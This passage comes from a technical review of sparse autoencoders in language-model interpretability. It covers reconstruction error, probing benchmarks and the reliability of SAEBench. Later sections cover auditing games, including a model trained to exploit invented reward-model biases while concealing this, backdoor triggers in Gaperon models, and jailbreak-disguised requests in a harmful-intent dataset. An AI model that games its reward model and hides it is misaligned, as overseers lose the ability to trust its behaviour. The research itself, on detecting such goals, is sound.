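Squared error gives each direction a weight equal to the variance of the activations along it. Deshpande compares this with the cost of losing the direction for someone who fits linear probes. If a reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, omitting one with variance v adds v to the squared error. Averaged over all possible linear readings, it adds

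(v / (v + r))²

to their distortion, where r is a small constant that depends on how strongly the probe penalises large weights. Take r = 0.1 and two directions with variances of 100 and 1. In squared error, losing the first is 100 times as bad. For the probes, the costs are 0.998 and 0.826. Once a direction is strong enough to read, extra variance hardly makes it more useful, but an SAE's loss continues to reward it.

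Massive activations take this to an extreme. These are enormous values that many language models produce in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. They are mostly the same whatever the text is about, and they help to control where attention goes. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lay along the single direction in which activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten language models, its share s was between 70 and 99.9%. The total unexplained variance U is then a weighted average:

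U = s · U(main direction) + (1 − s) · U(everything else)

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so U, the unexplained share of the total variance, is close to (1 − s) times the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction, where s is the main direction's share of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, so the usual score made the error look about 890 times smaller. If a variable in this model accounted for 5% of the variance outside the main direction, an SAE could lose it completely and the explained share of the total variance would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points.

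The distortion is smaller in other models. In Gemma 2 9B, s was 70%, which makes the error outside the main direction look about 3.3 times smaller than it is. Leaving out the first token reduced s from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but s stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Engels, Smith and Tegmark left out the first 200 tokens of every passage, so an effect confined to the first token can't explain their results.

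A few tokens can also dominate the error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAEs' squared error. A score pooled over all tokens would mostly measure how well the SAEs reconstruct those few, so the paper excludes them.

Massive activations also distort judgements about how important individual latents are. Latents can be ranked by setting each to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different starting point. The SAEs had rebuilt the main direction of the massive activations from several latents whose components perpendicular to it cancelled out, so removing one latent left an error in those other directions. These latents looked important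 mainly because of how that SAE had divided up the main direction.

Removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the output largely fixed the ranking. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then reappeared in other runs. The change also reduced the error outside the main direction by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models. The remaining error is still a substantial part of the variance. It isn't a sign of unusually bad SAEs, because even before this change they had done better than a standard method that used the same number of components.

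Variance can also understate how much a component affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and others that gave each word a direction based on how activations affect the chance of producing that word. When the model was asked to talk about a concept, the 16 best-fitting directions accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the concept's vector. Swapping this component for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Losing this component could therefore be serious, but the study did not test whether SAEs preserve it.

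An SAE can also make the opposite mistake and use latents to represent variance that doesn't matter to the model's output. In a 2024 study by Braun and others, the direction with the highest variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

*ReSAE* (2026) gives a more practical example from Pythia-1.4B, a public language model. It trains each SAE only on the part of a layer's activations that a linear map from earlier activations can't predict. These SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86%, compared with 82 to 90%), but when several layers were replaced at once, the model predicted text better with their reconstructions than with those of ordinary SAEs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*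 (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B. It found that unexplained variance was almost unrelated to errors in predicting how combinations of latents affect behaviour, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.03.

### Looking for a known variable in the residual

To find out whether the residual contains a particular variable, experimenters can apply the comparison of probes on x, z, x̂ and e described earlier, together with a probe that receives both z and e. Since x = Dz + c + e, any linear probe on x is also a linear probe on this pair. With enough data, the combined probe must therefore do at least as well as the probe on x. Provided that the probe on x succeeds, the other results have these meanings:

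| Latents z, compared with x | Residual e alone | z and e together | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good | Near chance | No better than z | The latents carry the variable, and the residual adds nothing |
| As good | Good | No better than z | The latents carry the variable, but a copy remains in the residual |
| Worse | Good | Better than z | The latents have lost information that is easy to read from the residual |
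| Worse | Near chance | Better than z | The latents miss some cases, and the residual helps only when the probe also sees the latents |
| Worse | Any result | No better than z | The combined probe is badly fitted or has too little data |

If the probe on x̂ does worse than the probe on z, the decoder has made the variable harder to read, which matters only to someone who uses the reconstruction.

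Only a few of the available studies look for a known variable in the residual, and none tested z and e together. The study of fine-tuning data came closest, but its finding that e reveals training documents better than x̂ fits both the second and third rows of the table, and a person reading the latents would be missing something only in the third.

Smith and colleagues' results imply that the residual e carries information about harmful intent, though they did not probe it for this. Their reconstruction probe did worse than the activation probe mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The two probes' inputs differ only by e, so the activation probe's advantage must have come from e. The gap may appear mainly on unfamiliar prompts because SAEs reconstruct them less accurately. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that such inputs tend to activate more latents and often leave a larger error.

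Makelov and colleagues' necessity test measured how the residual affected the model's behaviour. The residuals of their task SAEs contained little information that GPT-2 could use to predict the right name, whereas the error terms in the verb experiment could change the answer. These results are compatible because the first concerns specialised SAEs at a few attention heads and the second concerns general SAEs across many layers.

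Probes on a few latents can't replace these tests. Marks argued in an online exchange that even an SAE that missed nothing might not help such probes outperform ordinary ones on unfamiliar data. A classifier may need many concepts. A poor result from a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that the SAE left information in the residual, and a good result doesn't show that the residual is empty.

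### SAEs for one domain

If an SAE has too few latents to represent everything in a large model, one remedy is to train it on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers containing 50 million tokens. A general SAE uses many of its latents for patterns common to all kinds of text, and the medical SAEs could use that capacity for clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

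O'Neill and colleagues' domain-specific SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Google's general SAEs at the same L0. Their residual was smaller, and a linear regression could predict less of it. The researchers take this as evidence that the SAEs had learned most of the linear features, and conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires.

The improvement in reconstruction is large, but the conclusion is too strong. A latent that misses a fifth of its cases leaves an error that is mostly nonlinear, so a residual with little linear structure can still hold information that the latents lack. Testing completeness would require a labelled medical variable, such as the diagnosis in a case description, and probes for it on both the latents z and the residual e.

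Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on chat data. They continued training general SAEs on conversations, which narrowed the AUROC gap between reconstruction and activation probes on unfamiliar prompts from 0.048 to 0.039. Probes on small numbers of latents improved more, closing about half of their gap. The reconstruction was still missing a good deal of the useful information after this training.

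A narrower SAE also has to be trained on the right domain. Someone who wants to know how a model handles medical questions can choose the training text in advance, but someone looking for an unexpected behaviour may not know which domain it will appear in. Dorrell found that relations between latents changed on foreign languages and code, which is a reason not to rely on an SAE on text very different from its training data.

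Deshpande's modified loss protects named variables instead of a whole domain. In an artificial dataset, he marked a group of weak features as important and added a term that penalised distortion of linear readings from them. This distortion was 25% lower than with ordinary training and fell in all ten runs, with no observed worsening of reconstruction. The protection extended to new combinations of the marked features. On Pythia, a version of the loss that favoured no particular variables did not improve probes limited to a few latents, so keeping a variable readable in the reconstruction didn't make it easier to find in the dictionary.

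## Labelled concepts in language models, and how far the benchmark scores can be trusted

No program can compute whether a request is harmful or a sentence is grammatical, so experiments on such concepts have to use human labels. Some labels are wrong, and the model's version of a concept may cover different cases from the labellers' version. But these are the concepts that most users of SAEs care about, and labelled datasets already exist for many of them.

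### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They built their SAE probes as follows:

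1. Encode the activations with a Gemma Scope SAE.
2. For each latent, compare its average value on positive and negative training examples, and keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic probe on those latents.

They expected these probes to do best when the training data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful units should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set.

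Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and recorded how it did on the test data, because picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores would have inflated the SAEs' results. They then checked whether the average AUROC rose when SAE probes were among the options.

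With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC fell slightly. Harder conditions did not help the SAEs:

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
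| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Translated or altered test texts, 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

An SAE that was complete for every concept would still add nothing if a probe could already read those concepts from the activations, so the absence of a gain doesn't by itself show that the latents lack information. The better evidence of a shortfall is that SAE probes scored below logistic regression on average in all these conditions. But they used at most 128 latents, and they did better with more latents, so a probe on the whole code might have closed more of the gap.

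Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines similar access to the whole prompt, using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their earlier wins had depended on a weak baseline.

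*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion post, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative. Weak baselines may not explain every positive result. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another study in which SAE classifiers beat single-token baselines, and they warn that its models, data and methods differ too much to attribute the whole disagreement to the baselines.

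Newer SAE designs did not clearly improve probing performance either. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, performance rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues also expected sparse probes to perform better on unfamiliar data. In a test they had deliberately made difficult, a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, while SAE probes fell behind.

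The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They also wrapped harmful text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. They labelled each request by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

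The unfamiliar test set contained 3,850 examples from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that the 4,046 training examples did not include. The new tasks were to repeat a text in capitals and to list synonyms for its key words. A probe that had only learned to recognise violent words or role-play instructions would have failed on many of these examples.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the SAE probes' poorer results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. The SAE may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. It may also represent accidental cues as clearly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. They suspect a mixture of these. The second explanation has some direct support, because a probe on the SAE's reconstruction also lost accuracy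 on the unfamiliar set.

When Marks questioned online what sparse probing can show, a DeepMind researcher replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The DeepMind team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority after these results and other groups' failures with steering and removing knowledge from models. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and debugging models.

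### When the label and the model disagree

Another reader in that exchange suggested that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, which matches the labellers' concept in most cases but not all. A probe trained on the labels would then learn the labellers' concept, while a good SAE should learn the model's and so score worse. The reader proposed testing SAEs on the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it refuses a request.

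In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent is a poor detector of mentions of living rooms in general, but it may accurately describe something the model represents about the English phrase.

Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. The researchers asked a language model to rank the eight latents in a probe by relevance, then dropped the lower-ranked ones. On two tasks, this raised the AUROC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the alteration had lowered it.

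Wrong labels can also make a probe look better than it is. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its AUROC was only 0.76. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels looked ungrammatical. The researchers asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

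On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents, which agreed considerably more often than logistic regression on the activations. This makes sense if the probes had learned some of the labellers' mistakes. On the whole test set, all three methods were about equally accurate. The example involves only one of the SAE's million latents, and the three judges may make the same mistakes about grammar as Gemma, but it shows why a probe's score is not always an upper limit for the SAE.

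*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* separates what a latent could represent from what it learns. It treats a concept as a set of examples and analyzes when the inputs that activate a latent can match that set. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. A linear probe uses the same kind of boundary, so when a probe is nearly perfect, a nearly perfect latent is also possible. If the autoencoder has no such latent, training has failed to produce it.

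The paper also considers a rule that requires every latent in a group to fire together. Such a group can exclude more unwanted examples than one latent can, so the rule suits latents that are too broad. It still fails if unwanted examples lie in the space between the concept's own examples. It is also a poor test for a concept that the SAE has split, because latents that each fire on a different part of a class rarely fire together. The paper applies the rule to image embeddings from ten classes of photographs.

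### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results concern only one use of SAEs: detecting a concept named in advance, or making the model express it. They accept that other methods are often better at this. They cite a study of 500 concepts in which four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making the model express a concept.

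Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap in controlling which language a model writes in. A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, compared with 42.3 for one computed from SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

Peng and colleagues think SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline attract readers. A probe needs a list of properties to test, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates.

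Their best evidence comes from work by Movva and others on generating hypotheses. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts. They selected latents that predicted a target such as reader engagement, and asked a language model to describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Because the comparison includes several alternatives, it is good evidence that SAEs can help people discover patterns in text. It is weaker evidence that they help with auditing a model, since the patterns concern the texts and their readers.

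Other examples are discoveries about models themselves. Anthropic researchers asked a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". After that line, they found active units for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which later ended the second line. Editing these units confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Another group used SAEs to compare two versions of the OLMo 2 model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. These discoveries are real, but successful cases can't show how often the method fails.

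Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery, because the researcher can check each proposed concept against the data without using the latent again. This check removes false discoveries but can't reveal concepts the SAE missed. Suppose 50 concepts influence a model's decisions and the SAE has usable latents for 30 of them. An analyst proposes all 30, along with 10 that turn out to have no influence. Checking removes the 10 mistakes, but it doesn't show the analyst that 20 concepts are missing.

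A wrong description of a latent can also hide a concept that the SAE has found. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They noticed the mistake because they had labels for Italy. Someone looking for unknown concepts would probably have skipped this latent.

Finding faults in datasets is a more direct way to compare SAEs with simpler methods of discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training their final probes, so the SAE helped them train the successful linear probe. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear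 probes alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One of the most predictive latents responded to punctuation and had an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary logistic probe, which they ran over 2.8 million tokens of general text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also exposed the wrong labels in CoLA.

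So SAEs were not necessary for these discoveries, although the comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because the researchers already knew what the SAE had found when they examined the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe gives only one direction, while an SAE can separate several independent clues. In the exchange with Marks, one researcher still saw SAEs as useful for generating hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they were better than methods that need no access to a model's activations.

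The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of Peng and colleagues' claim. SAEs can suggest true and useful concepts that a researcher had not thought of, but none of these studies measures what share of the unknown concepts SAEs find.

### What SAEBench measures

Many researchers compare SAE designs with *SAEBench*, a collection of tests that includes the absorption score and measures of reconstruction. Chanin describes six tests of overall quality:

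| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train probes on a few latents to classify text by language, profession or topic, using 5 datasets |
| Larger probing test | Do the same with the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, then delete the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears |
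| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents that most damage a probe for one profession, and compare this with the damage to probes for other professions |
| Automated interpretation | Have one language model describe a latent and another use the description to predict when the latent fires |
| *RAVEL* | Edit latents to change one fact about an entity while leaving other facts alone |

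The two probing tests come closest to measuring completeness, but only for someone who uses a few latents. None of the six tests probes the residual.

Automated interpretation can give a high score to an SAE that explains very little. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. The average score over latents would be excellent because the word-pair latents far outnumber the others. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent by how often it fires, which would expose the problem. *SAEBench* instead draws latents at random with equal weight by default.

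### Noise between repeated runs

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.9s

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The factor 2.78 allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from only five runs.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
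|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probing test, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| *RAVEL*, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The threshold for TPP is almost as large as the score itself. The other tests are steadier, but scores also vary from one training run to the next. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven of the scores distinguished the variants reliably: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the larger probing test, and the *RAVEL* disentanglement score. On SCR with 10 deletions, a different variant scored highest in each round of training, so someone who trained each variant only once would have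 chosen a design largely by luck.

### An exact SAE that scores badly

Repeatable scores can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, whose features are known. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs at seven values of L0. He also built by hand an ideal SAE that a good test should rank first. It has the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and exactly the right value for each latent.

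With 10 deletions, the standard setting, SCR ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because the ideal SAE stores an unwanted feature in a single latent, so the other nine deletions remove features that the probe may need. If so, more deletions would do more harm to good SAEs. The correlation between an SAE's rank on SCR and how well its directions matched the true ones was 0.65 with 10 deletions but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores with 500 deletions.

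TPP scores had almost no correlation with the true match when the test deleted 10 latents. They had some correlation when it deleted more, but the correlation was even stronger when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to include. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

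Sparse probing did better. When each task combined a feature the SAEs were expected to have learned with one they were not, the correlation with the true match rose from 0.55 for one latent to 0.82 for sixteen. For the features they were not expected to have learned, the correlations were mostly weak or negative, as they should be.

Probes that could use 16 latents exceeded 99% accuracy on single features for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between matched latents and true features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore recover a feature almost perfectly from a mediocre dictionary.

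The 99% figure also depends on the test data, half of which contained the feature. Suppose a probe is right 99% of the time both when a feature is present and when it is absent, and one in a thousand activations contains the feature. Among 100,000 activations, the probe would find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 999 false alarms. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour would find the probe much less useful than its score suggests.

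### Which part of the SAE a test examines

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder's directions, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and set the threshold to keep L0 about the same.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
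|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| *RAVEL*, disentanglement score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or automated interpretation, because both tests use only the latents' values. A good score on either is therefore not evidence that the dictionary is correct. The random SAE scored clearly worse on probing, but its score of 0.744 was still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Without this control, a researcher might conclude from such a score that the SAE had learned something.

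### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a less drastic control, in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values and the rest trains normally. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random dictionary directions while the encoder learns when to use them. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random reading directions while the thresholds and dictionary train. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

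The paper reports that these baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs. On automated interpretation they reached 0.87 against 0.90, and on probing with a single latent 0.69 against 0.72. On *RAVEL* they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The comparison looks less even when each baseline has its own row, as here for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | *RAVEL* |
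|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every benchmark. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing but does much worse on *RAVEL*, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on *RAVEL* but does worse on probing.

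Much of this pattern can be explained by which parts of the SAE each baseline trains. Chanin's shuffled SAE showed that probing and automated interpretation don't use the decoder, so an SAE with a trained encoder and a random decoder should do fairly well on both. The baseline with a frozen encoder is a more informative control for these tests, and it does worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on automated interpretation, where guessing scores 0.5.

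The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can move a soft-frozen latent a long way towards a feature, though not align them completely. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, the *RAVEL* score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the concern about *RAVEL* remains.

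The paper gives another reason to suspect that learned directions matter less than people assume. After 5% of training, one ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance (86% at the end of training), even though most of its dictionary directions had hardly moved from their random starting points.

The researchers compared trained SAEs with the baselines across two SAE designs and three layers, with three training runs each, to find out which tests distinguish them. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and on *RAVEL* in 20. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as evidence of equality, especially as Chanin found that single-latent probing can't reliably detect a difference of 0.03 between two single runs. Probes on five latents showed a somewhat wider gap on average,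 with the best baseline's accuracy 3 to 8% lower than the trained SAE's in relative terms.

Explained variance detects training best, but it is a poor guide to whether an SAE has captured a particular concept. The benchmark's tests on named concepts detect training less well, probably because many of the concepts are broad. A text's language or topic affects much of the activation, so some of 70,000 latents will track it by chance. Chance matches are less likely with more specific variables. On the indirect-object task, which uses such variables, a frozen decoder gave much less control than a trained one.

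## Behaviours deliberately trained into models for auditors to find

Safety auditors usually look for something more specific than a text's topic, such as a hidden goal that shapes a model's answers. Ordinary models come with no record of such goals, so researchers train a behaviour into a model themselves and ask auditors who know nothing about the training to find it. They call the trained model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game.

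The training records show what the researchers taught the model, and tests can confirm that it learned the behaviour, but nobody knows in advance how the model represents it. The model might store a hidden goal along one direction, as dozens of separate habits, or in a form that appears only at a few tokens. If an SAE shows no sign of the goal, the SAE may have missed it, or the activation may not have contained it.

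A probe on the activation could settle that question for chess squares, because a square holds a given piece in some positions and not in others. A model with a hidden goal has that goal on every input, so a single model provides no negative examples for a probe. Researchers instead score the auditor's final report. Triggers are easier to study because a trigger appears in only some inputs, so each latent can be given an F1 score as usual.

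### A model that exploits its reward model

Marks and others at Anthropic built a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku for a blinded audit in 2025, and other researchers there have since reused it. Its hidden goal is to get high scores from its reward model, which rates answers during training in place of a human judge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without admitting it.

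To win, an auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploit what it has learned about errors in reward models.

SAEs have helped with this task, but only when their training data contained the answer. In experiments by Bricken and others, an automated auditing agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

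An auditor with access to those documents can find the goal without an SAE. In the researchers' own experiment, agents that could search the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

The same experiment compared SAEs with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA rebuilds activations from a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards accurate reconstruction.

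The researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not mention the invented study. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it was unaware of the original audit. They varied which tools and training data it could use:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Made success possible | No reliable improvement |
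| Pretraining data only | No benefit, because text search already did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

Agents with all the data did worse than agents with only the pretraining data. They seemed to assume the problem came from later training, so they mostly searched the data from that stage and missed the invented study.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a companion article, reports that agents with no training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

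The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. Lindsey and others had earlier found a feature for that idea at the same layer, so the activation probably held the information and the SAE failed to give it a usable latent.

The NLA's success is weaker evidence about what the activation held. The copy that writes the explanations started out as the audited model, so it had already learned about the invented study and could have mentioned it without reading it from the activation. But that knowledge alone was not enough, because NLAs trained at a later layer started from the same model and never mentioned reward-model bias, although they often named individual biases. The SAE had no such knowledge, so the comparison between the two tools was still unequal.

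The grading may also have favoured the NLA somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using an earlier rubric that the researchers had extended to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. They adjusted the rubric until the resulting grades matched their own on 22 reports, then kept it fixed.

Agents with an NLA succeed in only 12 to 15% of runs, but an auditor can run them more than once. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed 72 to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for agents without an NLA. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

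### More models and other tools

The hidden-objective results all come from one model, so they could depend on the details of its training. *AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 language models with different hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator that researchers can equip with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped the investigator, but it did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts.

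The benchmark also revealed a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools did well when tested alone but did not help the investigator find the hidden behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the SAE scores in earlier experiments, nearly all of which measure the SAE by itself. A latent with an F1 of 0.9 helps an investigator only if the investigator finds it, understands it and gives it enough weight against other evidence.

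Success on *AuditBench* also varied greatly with how the researchers trained the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were among the easier to audit. The hidden-objective model learned about reward-model bias from such documents, so results from auditing it may not generalise well to other targets.

Another alternative to SAEs is to examine the model's own neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies the neurons in MLP blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. A neuron therefore works much like an SAE latent and its dictionary direction, except that the neuron is part of the model's own computation.

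Researchers compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models included some with backdoors, some that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text without any labels, generally better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

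Neurons avoid one problem the SAE had in the hidden-objective audit. An SAE can lack a latent for an idea because the idea was rare or absent in its training data, whereas neurons are already in the model and need no training data. This doesn't show that neurons are better for finding hidden behaviours. To test that, researchers would have to give the same auditor each tool in turn on the same models. The comparison with the original model is also a considerable advantage that an outside auditor may not have.

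### Latents that detect a trigger and latents that control the response

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless backdoors in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. One fixed phrase makes these models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. The researchers knew both phrases, so their experiments test what the latents contain, not whether an auditor would discover the triggers.

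They trained SAEs at several layers and measured how well each latent distinguished the last token of the trigger from random text in the model's training data and from plain requests to translate something into the target language, French. The translation requests ruled out latents that respond to French in general.

They then tested whether the best latents affected the output:

1. On prompts with the trigger, replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the candidate latents to zero, and measure how much less often the model switches language.
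2. On ordinary English prompts, add one latent's dictionary direction to the activation and measure how often the model switches.

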